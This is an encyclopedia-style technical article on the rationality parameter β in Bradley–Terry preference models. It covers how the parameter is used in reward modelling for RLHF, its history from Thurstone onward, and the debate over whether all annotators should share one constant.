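# The rationality parameter in the Bradley–Terry model and the assumption that all annotators are equally rational

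## What the rationality parameter is

The rationality parameter (β) is a constant in statistical models of how people choose between options. It sets how closely a person's choices follow the difference in value between the options. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person picks the more valuable option more reliably. These models matter in artificial intelligence because developers train language models partly on human comparisons, and learning from a comparison requires an assumption about how people make it. Developers nearly always assume the same value of β for every person and every pair of options.

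### From comparisons to a trained language model

A language model is a program that writes text by assigning probabilities to the next piece. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers usually train one. The model first learns language and general knowledge from a very large body of text, then learns to imitate a smaller set of good answers that people have written. Good written answers are expensive, though, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness often have no single correct answer to imitate. People usually find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

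Developers show an annotator two answers to the same question and ask which is better. The annotator is usually a person but can be another model. In an example Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a public collection of such judgments, someone asks who the South African president is. One model's answer is "Jacob Zuma". Another model's answer is Cyril Ramaphosa, with a note that the position may have changed since the model's last update. The annotator prefers the second answer.

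Developers fit a reward model to many comparisons of this kind. They typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, the reward, which estimates how much people value the answer. Nobody observes the reward directly. For each comparison, the fitting procedure computes the reward gap between the chosen and the rejected answer, converts that gap into the probability that an annotator would make this choice, and adjusts the network to raise that probability.

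The last stage is reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. If developers let this run freely, the language model can drift towards answers that exploit mistakes in the reward model. They therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting point, and maximize

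expected reward − τ × KL(trained model, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is the strength of the KL penalty. In this pipeline, the annotators' judgments influence the language model only through the rewards. A wrong assumption about how annotators choose therefore affects the rewards and, through them, the language model's behaviour.

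### The formula

The usual way to turn a reward gap into a probability is the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of the two options. The function σ, called the sigmoid or logistic function, is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at z = 0. Equivalently, the odds of choosing A over B are e raised to the power β(r(A) − r(B)). When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, different values of β give the following results.

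| β | Probability of choosing A | Odds on A | Choices of B per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.37 to 1 | 731 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 to 1 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.6 to 1 | 378 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.7 to 1 | 269 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 7.4 to 1 | 119 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 148 to 1 | 7 |

A negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse option, as an adversarial annotator might. Since β always multiplies the reward gap, its size is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards. Many papers leave β out of the formula, which is equivalent to setting it to 1.

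During fitting, β affects how strongly a surprising choice by an annotator changes the reward model. Developers minimize the negative logarithm of the probability of each observed choice. Suppose the current reward for A is 1 higher than the reward for B, and an annotator picks B. With β = 0.5, this choice was fairly likely under the model, and the gradient that reduces the gap is 0.31 (β times the probability that the model had given to A). With β = 5, the choice had a probability of less than one in a hundred, and the gradient is 4.97, sixteen times as large. Developers who fix β in advance are therefore deciding how readily to treat a contrary choice as a slip.

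### Noisy perception

One way to derive the formula is to assume that annotators perceive values with error. An annotator sees the values of A and B as r(A) and r(B), each plus an independent random error, and picks whichever looks higher. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) goes through the calculation for errors that follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that describes the largest of many random draws.

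Let the Gumbel distribution have scale 1/β, and write w(A) for e^(βr(A)) and w(B) for e^(βr(B)). The probability that the perceived value of A falls below some number x is then

F_A(x) = exp(−w(A) e^(−βx)),

and the same holds for B with w(B). To find how often A looks better, take each value x that A might appear to have, multiply its probability density by the chance that B appears lower than x, and add up over all x:

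P(A preferred to B) = ∫ F_A′(x) F_B(x) dx = ∫ β w(A) e^(−βx) exp(−(w(A) + w(B)) e^(−βx)) dx.

The last integrand is w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)) times the derivative of a function that increases from 0 to 1, so the integral equals w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)). Dividing top and bottom by w(A) gives 1/(1 + e^(−β(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

So in this derivation β is the inverse of the noise scale. The standard deviation of the Gumbel disturbance is about 1.28/β. At β = 1, the perceived value of an option typically differs from its reward by a little more than one unit, and at β = 5 by about a quarter of a unit. 1/β is called the temperature, a term from physics, where hotter systems spread more evenly over their possible states.

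The psychologist Louis Thurstone had used the same model with normally distributed noise. If both noise terms have standard deviation s, the probability becomes Φ((r(A) − r(B))/(√2 s)), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and 1/s takes the place of β. Hamilton and colleagues report an argument from 1967 for each choice of distribution. The noise tends to the normal distribution if a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, and to the Gumbel distribution, for most familiar kinds of stimulus, if it is the strongest of them.

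In practice, the logistic and normal models usually fit data about equally well, but their predictions differ when the gap between options is large. If both predict the correct choice 73 percent of the time at a gap of 1, then at a gap of 5 the logistic model predicts a wrong choice about once in 150 comparisons, and the normal model about once in 1,000. A careless answer to an easy question is therefore much less likely under the normal model.

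*Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (Pitis, 2026) reviews the arguments for the logistic curve and adds a new one. Most of these arguments centre on the condition that the relative odds of two options should not change when other options are added or removed. With three or more options, this condition and the requirement that better options get higher probability force the exponential form. With only two, every increasing function of the reward gap satisfies the condition, so it does not support the logistic curve in the pairwise comparisons that train reward models. Hamilton and colleagues show that requiring odds to multiply along a chain does single out the logistic curve for pairs. If people favour A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 2 to 1, they must favour A over C by 6 to 1. This is a claim about people that data could contradict. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on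 the theory of deep learning, accordingly treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complicated feedback process.

### From handwriting to reward learning

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) sought to measure things that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. It started from the observation that one observer gives different answers about the same pair on different occasions. Thurstone attached the resulting spread to the specimens rather than the observer. Each specimen had its own "discriminal dispersion", which was large if the specimen was ambiguous. He made all the spreads equal only in Case V, the last and simplest of his five cases, which he recommended for rather coarse scaling. The closest precursor to a single β was thus a simplification that saved arithmetic. Thurstone thought it safe to move from one observer to many "if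 the group is not split in some curious way with prejudices".

The logistic version appeared in 1928, when Ernst Zermelo used it to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 while working on taste tests. Their formula was w(A)/(w(A) + w(B)), with a positive "worth" w for each item and no slope constant. Bradley (1982) explains in *Paired Comparisons* that they fixed the scale by making the worths add up to 1. Later authors who write a worth as e^(βr) split one number into a value, r, and a slope, β, which the original model did not need to do. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the rule to any number of options, so that people choose each option with a probability proportional to its worth.

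*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the rule to train machine-learning agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which they preferred, usually within three to five seconds. The formula had no explicit β, but Christiano and colleagues allowed for error by assuming a 10 percent chance that the contractor answers at random, because people make some mistakes however large the difference in reward. The probability of choosing A is then 0.9σ(r(A) − r(B)) + 0.05, which never exceeds 95 percent.

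Lowering β cannot reproduce the effect of random answers. With the random answers included, the model predicts 5.6 percent wrong choices at a gap of 5 and 29 percent at a gap of 1. To get the same 5.6 percent from the slope alone, β would have to fall to about 0.56, and the model would then predict 36 percent wrong choices at a gap of 1. Inattention and difficulty telling close options apart produce different patterns of errors, and a single slope has to account for both. The 10 percent rate of random answers was also the same for every contractor.

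The slope is called "rationality" in related research on robots that infer what people want from what they do. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats comparisons, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off as choices of one type. The person chooses from a set of options, sometimes an unspoken one, and picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × reward). Such people are called Boltzmann-rational, after the physicist whose formula has the same form, and Jeon and colleagues describe β as modelling "how rational the human is". As β goes to infinity, the probability of choosing anything but the best option falls to zero, and each choice becomes a hard constraint on the reward.

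They also derive the formula without perceptual noise. They assume only that a person is content with an option that falls short of the best by at most ε on average, and they pick the most random choice pattern within that limit. The result is the Boltzmann formula, with a β that falls as ε grows. For two options one unit apart, a tolerated shortfall of 0.27 corresponds to β = 1 and a shortfall of 0.12 to β = 2. On this account, a low β comes from being easily satisfied. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) interprets β as the effort a person can spend finding out which options are good. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) uses it to represent an inability to optimize the true reward. These accounts describe different mental processes but lead to the same formula, so a fitted value of β cannot be used to tell which is correct.

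### Other constants with the same name

The letter β has a second, very common use in this field. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, write the Bradley–Terry formula with no constant and then, a few lines later, use β for the strength of the KL penalty. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, do the same. The usage is firmly established in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rests on the fact that the ideal outcome of the penalized training has a known form: it gives each answer its starting probability times e^(reward/τ), up to a common factor. Turned round, this expresses the reward gap through the model's own probabilities, and the chance that an annotator prefers A becomes

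σ(τ × [log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))]),

where π is the trained model and π₀ the starting one. Papers on DPO write β for τ, and the result looks just like a Bradley–Terry formula with a rationality parameter in front. The actual rationality parameter has silently become 1; with both constants written out, the factor in front would be βτ.

The rationality parameter describes how consistent annotators are before any training starts, while the KL penalty strength is a setting that a developer picks. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and their rewards differ by 1. The ideal trained model is then 7.4 times as likely to give the better answer as the worse one with τ = 0.5, and about 22,000 times as likely with τ = 0.1, regardless of how consistent the annotators were. Confusingly, Pitis writes the KL penalty strength as 1/β, because the inverse of τ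 appears where β does in a model of choice.

A language model's sampling temperature is a third constant. To choose each word, a program divides the model's score for every possible next word by the temperature, then draws a word with probability proportional to the exponential of the result. A low temperature makes the text more predictable. The formula is again the Boltzmann one, but it describes how the finished model writes, and users can change the temperature from one request to the next. Sampling temperature is related to β when a language model serves as the annotator. If its scores for the answers "A" and "B" differ by d, sampling at temperature T yields "A" with probability σ(d/T), so a higher temperature makes this annotator behave as if its β were lower, although d need not be proportional to any reward gap.

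Engineers also use a temperature to calibrate classifiers, which means making the predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. After training, they divide the classifier's scores by a single number that they choose using held-out data. They can calibrate a reward model the same way because it is a classifier of comparisons. The resulting temperature reflects both the noise in the annotators' answers and any overconfidence the reward model acquired in training, so it does not measure β alone.

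| Constant | What it does | What it describes | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationality parameter (β) | multiplies the reward gap in the choice probability | annotators | an assumption, or an estimate from their answers |
| KL penalty strength (τ, often also β) | multiplies the penalty for leaving the starting model | the training of the language model | the developer's choice before training |
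| Sampling temperature | divides the scores of possible next words | the language model as it writes | a setting for each use |
| Calibration temperature | divides a classifier's scores | the fit between predicted and observed frequencies | data held back from training |

### A loaded name

A low β means that an annotator's choices do not follow the modelled reward closely. Despite the name "rationality parameter", it does not show that the annotator is irrational. Haste, a vague question or two answers of nearly equal merit can all produce a low β, as can an annotator who cares about something the reward leaves out. For example, an annotator might always prefer the shorter answer in a set of comparisons where length is unrelated to the reward. She gives the same answers when asked again and never contradicts herself, but her estimated β is about 0, the same as for someone who chooses by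 tossing a coin.

Thurstone avoided this language. In *Three Psychophysical Laws* he pointed out that qualities like excellence have no objective standard for a correct judgment, and that the proportions in his law are "merely proportions of similar judgments". "Slope" or "precision" would be a more neutral name for the parameter. Liu and colleagues use "reliability" or "expertise", which are milder terms but still imply that the reward is right and the annotator falls short of it.

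### The equal-rationality assumption

Written out in full, the model would allow a different constant for each annotator j and each comparison k:

P(annotator j prefers A to B in comparison k) = σ(β_jk (r(A) − r(B))).

The equal-rationality assumption is that β_jk has the same value for all j and all k. It is easy to overlook because it is implicit in any formula that writes β without subscripts or leaves it out. Liu and colleagues point out that the standard formula implicitly treats all annotators as sharing one mechanism of preference. This is a stronger assumption than equal rationality, since it also gives everyone the same reward function r. Either equal rationality or a shared reward function can hold without the other.

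Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper has a small example of how pooling judges' answers can mislead. Two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets and compared each pair of diets five times. Each judge made ten comparisons involving the first diet, and one preferred it once while the other preferred it seven times. When the answers are pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, which is close to an even split. Taking β as 1, the widest reward gap between any two diets is 2.2 for the first judge, 1.15 for the second and 0.54 for the pooled data. Someone who had only the pooled answers would conclude that the diets hardly differ, or that the judges could hardly taste the difference. Bradley's test finds no clear difference between the diets in the pooled data, but it finds a disagreement between the judges that chance would produce only about once in sixty such experiments.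 The evidence is thin because each judge made only fifteen comparisons, but it shows how opposed preferences can look like noise when they are pooled.

Dumoulin and colleagues call a mismatch between the assumed and the actual behaviour of annotators "annotator misspecification", and show that it can produce badly tuned models. They regard the right assumption as an empirical question. Researchers have taken four positions on it:

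- One fixed constant is enough, because its value disappears into the scale of the rewards and the differences between annotators do little harm in practice.
- Each annotator needs a separate constant, because some people are more careful or more expert than others and their answers deserve more weight.
- The constant should change with the comparison, because the same person can be reliable on one kind of question and close to guessing on another.
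- Disagreement should not be described as noise at all, because people who answer differently often want different things, and no choice of slope can express that.

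## The view that one fixed constant is enough

Most developers set β to 1 for every annotator and every comparison, usually by leaving it out of the formula. The best argument for this is that a β shared by everyone only sets the scale of the rewards. If a developer chooses the wrong value, later stages of training can correct the scale without anyone knowing the right one.

### A choice of units

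In the Bradley–Terry formula, β and the rewards appear only in the product β(r(A) − r(B)). Multiply every reward by a positive number c and divide β by c:

σ((β/c)(c·r(A) − c·r(B))) = σ(β(r(A) − r(B))).

Halving β and doubling every reward gap leaves the probability of each comparison unchanged, so the likelihood, which is the product of these probabilities over the dataset, doesn't change either. Suppose annotators choose A over B 88 percent of the time. A model fits this with a reward gap of 1 if β = 2, a gap of 2 if β = 1, and a gap of 4 if β = 0.5. All three models make the same predictions, so more comparisons will not help anyone choose between them.

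Estimating β requires knowing a reward gap from some other source. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) estimates β by dividing the log-odds of choosing the better option by this gap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) states that, in general, β is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function that the researcher already knows. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the same problem in terms of noise, whose scale can be absorbed into the values of the options.

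*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) compares an annotator who makes Boltzmann errors, with a known β, to one who never errs. Unlimited comparisons from the first annotator determine the size of the reward gaps, while comparisons from the second never determine the scale and in some environments determine only the order. An annotator's errors therefore show how large the reward gaps are relative to that annotator's noise, and converting them to any other unit requires a value for β. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on new comparisons, its calibration and the behaviour it produces, and not treating its raw score as an absolute utility.

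### How the KL penalty absorbs a wrong β

The unit would still matter if the next stage of training depended on it. It does, but in a way that a developer can reverse. For a given question, the penalized objective is

Σ π(y) [r(y) − τ log(π(y)/π₀(y))],

where the sum runs over all possible answers y, and π and π₀ are again the trained and the starting model. Define p(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/τ) / Z, with Z chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(y) and substituting turns the objective into

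τ log Z − τ × KL(π, p).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals p. This distribution p is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/τ), the known form on which DPO is based, so it depends on the rewards only through the ratio r/τ.

If the annotators' actual constant is β_true and the developer assumes β_assumed, then with enough data the fitted rewards are the true rewards multiplied by β_true/β_assumed. Multiplying τ by the same factor restores the ratio and therefore the intended model. The table shows this for a question with three possible answers. The annotators have β = 2, so they choose A over B, and B over C, 88 percent of the time, and A over C 98 percent of the time. A developer who assumes β = 1 fits rewards of 4, 2 and 0 instead of the true 2, 1 and 0.

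| Answer | True reward | Starting probability | β = 2 assumed, τ = 1 | β = 1 assumed, τ = 1 | β = 1 assumed, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.34 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.28 |

With the wrong β and an unchanged penalty, the model moves much too far towards A. Doubling τ restores the intended probabilities exactly. The developer does not need to know that β was wrong, because a search over values of τ covers the same set of models whether or not β is right. A developer who picks τ by how far the trained model ends up from its starting point, or by how people rate its answers, will choose the same model either way.

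Researchers do vary the penalty strength τ. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares two training algorithms by running each at many values of τ and plotting the final reward against the distance from the starting model. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of penalty can materially change the model's final behaviour.

Someone who copies τ from another project without checking it does not get this protection. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies training on samples with a higher share of rewarded answers than the model would produce itself. One effect is to multiply the reward by a factor α but not the penalty, which scales the effective penalty by 1/α. In simulations with α between 1/16 and 64, values above 1 made the original objective rise until about step 70 and then fall as the model drifted too far. Values below 1 left training stuck at a much lower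 reward. A misjudged β changes the balance between reward and penalty in the same way.

### The same argument for direct preference optimization

DPO has no separate reward model whose scale could absorb a constant, but its formula contains the two constants only as their product, f = βτ, which multiplies Δ, the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. In the example above, f = 2. A developer who believes that β = 2 and chooses τ = 1 will get the same training run as one who believes that β = 1 and chooses τ = 2. Kruzhilov (2026) derives this result in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, with a noise scale in place of β, and concludes that trying different factors cannot by itself separate a change in annotator noise from a change in the scale of the reward or the penalty.

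Kruzhilov's paper also shows a problem with relying on tuning the factor. A small factor should let the model move far from its starting point, but it also makes every training step small, because the gradient of the DPO loss with respect to Δ has size f × σ(−fΔ), which is f/2 at the start of training. Kruzhilov trained a language model with four billion parameters on the HelpSteer3 preference data, using plain gradient descent at a fixed learning rate. The final KL divergence per token (a token is a word or piece of a word) was 0.04 with f = 0.0005, 1.00 with f = 0.0025, 0.54 with f = 0.01 and 0.01 with f = 0.3. With the smallest factor, the model had hardly moved when training ended.

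This does not refute the units argument, which concerns the best model for a given loss, not where a particular run stops. Kruzhilov proposes dividing the loss by f, which removes the effect on step size and leaves the best model unchanged. Retuning the learning rate also partly compensates. But a developer who expects to correct a wrong β by adjusting one number may have to adjust two.

### When only the order matters

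Some uses of a reward model depend only on the order of the rewards, not on the size of the gaps between them. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and a program returns the one with the highest reward. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 lead to the same choice as rewards of 100, 5 and −3. Sun and colleagues call a reward model order-consistent if it ranks every pair of answers as the true reward does, and they argue that this is enough for any optimization that works by sampling and selecting. Bradley–Terry is then one of several ways to learn the order. Annotators only have to rank two answers correctly more often than not, and more reliably as the gap between the true rewards grows.

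Sun and colleagues use β as a measure of an annotator's ability and calculate the share of labels that are correct if the two answers' rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The share is 67.5 percent when β²s² is 1, 77.8 percent when it is 4 and 84.3 percent when it is 10. Because the share depends only on the product βs, a careless annotator who sees very different answers can produce labels as accurate as those of a careful annotator who sees similar ones. A developer therefore cannot infer β from the error rate alone.

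They also ran simulations in which an existing reward model served as the true reward. Artificial annotators labelled 40,000 pairs with β set to values from 0.5 to 10, which made between 38 and 5 percent of the labels wrong. Bradley–Terry reward models were compared with ordinary classifiers that look at one answer at a time and predict whether it won its comparison. Each trained model was then used to pick the best of 500 answers. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong, and the classifiers held up better as errors became more common. If a method can produce a useful ranking without the Bradley–Terry formula, and so without a correct β, then the exact value of β can hardly be critical for this use. However, all the artificial annotators in a given run had the same β, so the simulations test the effect of misjudging a shared β, not the effect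 of differences between annotators.

Reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between rewards as well as their order. If a reward model scores the three answers in the table at 2, 1.9 and 0, it still ranks them correctly, but B becomes far too probable and no value of τ corrects this. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient becomes very small when the rewards for the answers of the model being trained vary little, so training can be slow even with a reward model that ranks perfectly. Neither problem comes from a wrong β shared by all annotators, which stretches or shrinks all the gaps by the same factor. The defence of a fixed constant in reinforcement learning therefore rests on the argument about τ, and order consistency helps only where the system selects among finished answers.

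### What developers fix in practice

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show little sign that developers think about the constant. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a reward model for text, images, video and audio, adopts the Bradley–Terry loss as "standard practice". *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default objective for reward modelling and writes it with no constant, as does *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026). *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the standard formula from a more general model by setting the scale of the logistic noise to 1, which makes it clearer what omitting the constant means.

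Reward models trained with β fixed at 1 do well by the usual measures. The strongest version of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a Bradley–Terry model with eight billion parameters, averages 88.6 across seven benchmarks. Such benchmarks mostly test whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Multiplying every reward by the same positive β does not change which answer scores higher, so high scores do not show that 1 was a good choice.

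Even researchers who account for differences between people tend to leave the constant out. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) fits a separate reward model to each user's comparisons, again without a β. This is harmless within one user's model, since the scale of the rewards also reflects that user's consistency. But the scores of a consistent user and an inconsistent user are then in different units, which matters when someone adds or averages them.

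### Where the argument fails with a single annotator

The units argument works only if the rewards can be rescaled freely to compensate for a wrong β. Three common features of reward learning prevent this, even when all the answers come from one person.

Regularization is the most common reason that the choice of constant matters. Developers often add a term to the loss that penalizes large rewards or large network weights, to avoid fitting noise in a small dataset. Suppose an annotator chooses A over B in 88 of 100 comparisons, and the developer adds a penalty of 5 times the squared reward gap. With β = 5, the fitted model predicts that the annotator will choose A 87 percent of the time. With β = 1 it predicts 76 percent, and with β = 0.2 only 53 percent. A smaller β requires a larger gap to explain the same choices, and the penalty discourages large gaps. In terms of u = β × gap, the penalty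 is 5u²/β², so fixing β also fixes how strong the regularization is. More data weakens the effect. With 8,800 choices of A out of 10,000, the model with β = 1 predicts 87.8 percent. Developers can also rescale the penalty, much as with τ, but only if they treat its strength as tunable. A Bayesian prior over rewards has the same effect, but rescaling it is harder to justify because the prior is supposed to express a belief about how large rewards are.

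Some reward models can only produce scores within a fixed range. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the largest possible gap is 1, and with β = 1 the model can never give a choice a probability above about 73 percent. β must be at least 2.9 to represent an annotator who is right 95 percent of the time on the clearest cases.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) faced this limit in *The Missing Coefficients*. They personalize a language model by blending expert versions of it, each trained for one quality of the output, with weights inferred from a user's comparisons. They fix the unit of reward by requiring the weights to be at least 0 and add up to 1, and by scaling the score differences to lie between −1 and 1. They therefore estimate a temperature for each user together with the weights, starting from a prior centred on a temperature of 2, or β = 0.5. In simulations that followed their model, the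 90 percent intervals for the weights divided by the temperature, the combination that comparisons inform most directly, contained the true values 88.9 percent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 percent after 25.

The third case is data that mix several kinds of judgment. Suppose a person compares written answers with β = 2 and spoken answers with β = 0.5, and the true gap is 1 in both a written pair and a spoken pair. She chooses the better written answer 88 percent of the time and the better spoken answer 62 percent. A model that assumes β = 1 throughout fits a gap of 2 to the first pair and 0.5 to the second, so one gap comes out four times as large as the other although they are equal. Multiplying all rewards by c changes both constants but not their ratio, and no single τ can correct both gaps. The same problem arises when different annotators have different constants.

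Some reward models are already trained on mixed data. *IdeaReward* (2026), a reward model for research ideas, trains on 19,670 pairs with the Bradley–Terry objective. Some of the preferences come from peer reviews, some from citation counts and some from comparisons that the researchers constructed artificially, partly with language models as judges. These sources are probably not equally noisy. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* combines six kinds of simulated feedback in ten reinforcement-learning environments and finds that varied feedback can produce strong reward models, but warns that each kind may carry its own biases.

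### What happens when researchers fit β

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) tested whether a default value of β is good enough. They observe that earlier work had either left β out or used one value, often chosen by rule of thumb, for every kind of feedback.

Ghosal and colleagues used a test environment of ten by ten tiles in four colours, with a goal in one corner. A reward function assigned a number to each colour, and a simulated robot had to infer these numbers from feedback. A person could demonstrate a route, compare two routes, or stop the robot along its route. The study considered only reward functions whose four numbers, taken as a vector, had length 1. The rewards therefore could not be rescaled to compensate for a different β, so β had a definite value and a wrong one could make the robot's estimates less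 accurate.

To estimate β, the researchers told the person which reward function to follow and found the β that best explained the resulting feedback. They used four reward functions for this, with five pieces of feedback each. The robot then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward function and inferred that function using the fitted β, a default of 1, or the true value. The researchers measured regret, the share of the achievable improvement over random movement that the robot lost by planning with the inferred reward.

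With simulated people who were Boltzmann-rational, the fitted β did about as well as the true one, and much better than the default when the feedback was very noisy. Overestimating β led to considerably worse plans, while underestimating it made little difference to regret but made the inferred numbers less accurate.

Three short proofs help to explain this. First, if the person never errs, the true reward function has the highest attainable likelihood under every assumed β, so a low value does not rule it out. Second, as the assumed β rises, the robot's belief concentrates on fewer reward functions. Third, if the person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially with the assumed β. For example, if two routes differ in reward by 1 and the person picks the worse one, the odds in favour of a reward function that swaps the two routes' rewards rise by a factor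 of 2.7 with an assumed β of 1, and by a factor of 22,000 with an assumed β of 10. With only five pieces of feedback, the other choices may not outweigh that mistake. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise anyone who cannot estimate β well to err on the low side.

People also make systematic mistakes, which no value of β describes correctly. The researchers simulated people who neglect the future, people who attend mainly to the most intense moments of a route, and people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes. Each simulated person chose with β = 1 based on these distorted values, so the default was in a sense correct. A fitted β still did better for the first two biases. When these two biases were both present at moderate strength, the average regret was 0.37 for the default, 0.11 for the fitted β and 0.05 for a robot given the exact biases. A lower fitted β makes the robot draw weaker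 conclusions from behaviour that the model cannot explain. Fitting did not help with optimism, or wherever a bias made all the candidate reward functions fit the behaviour about equally well.

The constant also affects which kind of feedback a robot should ask for. In the simulations, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons when people were fairly rational, but comparisons were more informative at low β, even when β was the same for both kinds of feedback. A demonstration can reveal more because it is a choice among all possible routes, but a person with a low β will often choose one that reveals little. For a comparison, the robot can choose two routes that separate the remaining hypotheses well. A robot that assumes too high a β for demonstrations will keep asking for them when it should ask for comparisons.

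Seven people then gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions on the same grid. Ghosal and colleagues deliberately made the demonstrations hard by having the marker move six steps a second and slide on if the person did not react. For the comparisons, people had unlimited time and saw how long each route spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested it on the fifth, which gave 35 trials. The fitted β worked better than the default when the robot learned from demonstrations (p = 0.02) and when it chose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). With comparisons alone, the difference was not significant (p = 0.34), because people answered them almost perfectly.

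The study is small, and its 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are not independent observations. It gives limited support for fitting β when feedback is difficult or mixed, and no reason to abandon the default for easy comparisons of a single kind. Comparing two long answers from a language model is often hard, so the result for coloured tiles may not carry over. A wrong β did harm in the grid, where the length of the reward vector was fixed, but a reward model with unrestricted outputs can compensate for it. The calibration step is the hardest part to transfer because it requires people to judge by a reward function that someone else has given them. Ghosal and colleagues suggest inferring β and the unknown reward together instead, but they did not try this, and they leave open how best to estimate β outside the laboratory.

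## The view that each annotator needs a separate constant

Annotators differ in how carefully they work and how much they know. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, attribute the uneven quality of crowdworkers' answers to limited knowledge of the subject, too little time or effort, and clicking through tasks for the money. With one constant for everybody, a careless answer influences the reward model as much as a careful one. A natural repair is to keep one reward function for all annotators but give each annotator j a separate constant:

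P(annotator j prefers A to B) = σ(β_j(r(A) − r(B))).

The constants then act as weights. Suppose that either A is better than B by 1 or B is better than A by 1, and nobody knows which. An annotator with β = 3 picks A, and two annotators with β = 1 pick B. The answer from the annotator with β = 3 multiplies the odds in favour of A by e³, or about 20, and each of the other two answers divides them by e, or about 2.7. The final odds are about 2.7 to 1 in favour of A, although the majority chose B. If all three annotators had β = 1, the same answers would favour B by about 2.7 to 1.

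### Ratios, levels and signs

Annotators' constants can be compared if the annotators share the same rewards. The log-odds that annotator j picks A over B are β_j times the reward gap between A and B. If two annotators judge the same pair many times, the gap is the same for both, so the ratio of their log-odds equals the ratio of their constants. For example, if the first picks A 95 percent of the time and the second 73 percent, their log-odds are about 3 and 1, so the first annotator's β is about three times the second's.

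The overall level of the constants remains unknown, for the same reason as with a single constant. The two annotators could have constants of 3 and 1 with a gap of 1, or 1.5 and 0.5 with a gap of 2. A developer has to fix the level by convention or find it from another kind of data.

The ratio of two annotators' constants can also be estimated only if their data are connected. If one annotator judges only poems and another only computer programs, doubling the rewards of all poems and halving the first annotator's constant changes no prediction, so the ratio cannot be determined. Their data can be connected even if they judge different pairs, because reward gaps add up. If one compares A with B and B with C, and the other compares A with C, both provide information about the gap between A and C. In language-model data, two annotators may have no answers in common, and then only the reward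 model connects them, since it computes every reward from the same network weights. The accuracy of the estimated ratio then depends on how well the reward model generalizes from one annotator's material to the other's.

Reversing the sign of every reward and every constant also leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The data therefore fit equally well whether most annotators are trying to help and the ranking is right, or most are adversaries and the ranking is reversed. Developers resolve this ambiguity by assuming that annotators, on the whole, prefer the better option.

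### A lower slope or a fixed rate of reversed answers

An older model describes unreliable annotators differently. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, introduced Crowd-BT, in which annotator k agrees with the true preference with probability η_k and reverses it otherwise. The true preference itself follows a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so

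P(annotator k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(r(A) − r(B)) + (1 − η_k) σ(r(B) − r(A)).

A perfect annotator has η = 1, a spammer has η = 0.5 and someone who always reverses the answer has η = 0. The rate of reversal does not depend on the gap. For Atari games, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 percent chance of a random answer, which is the special case in which everyone has η = 0.95.

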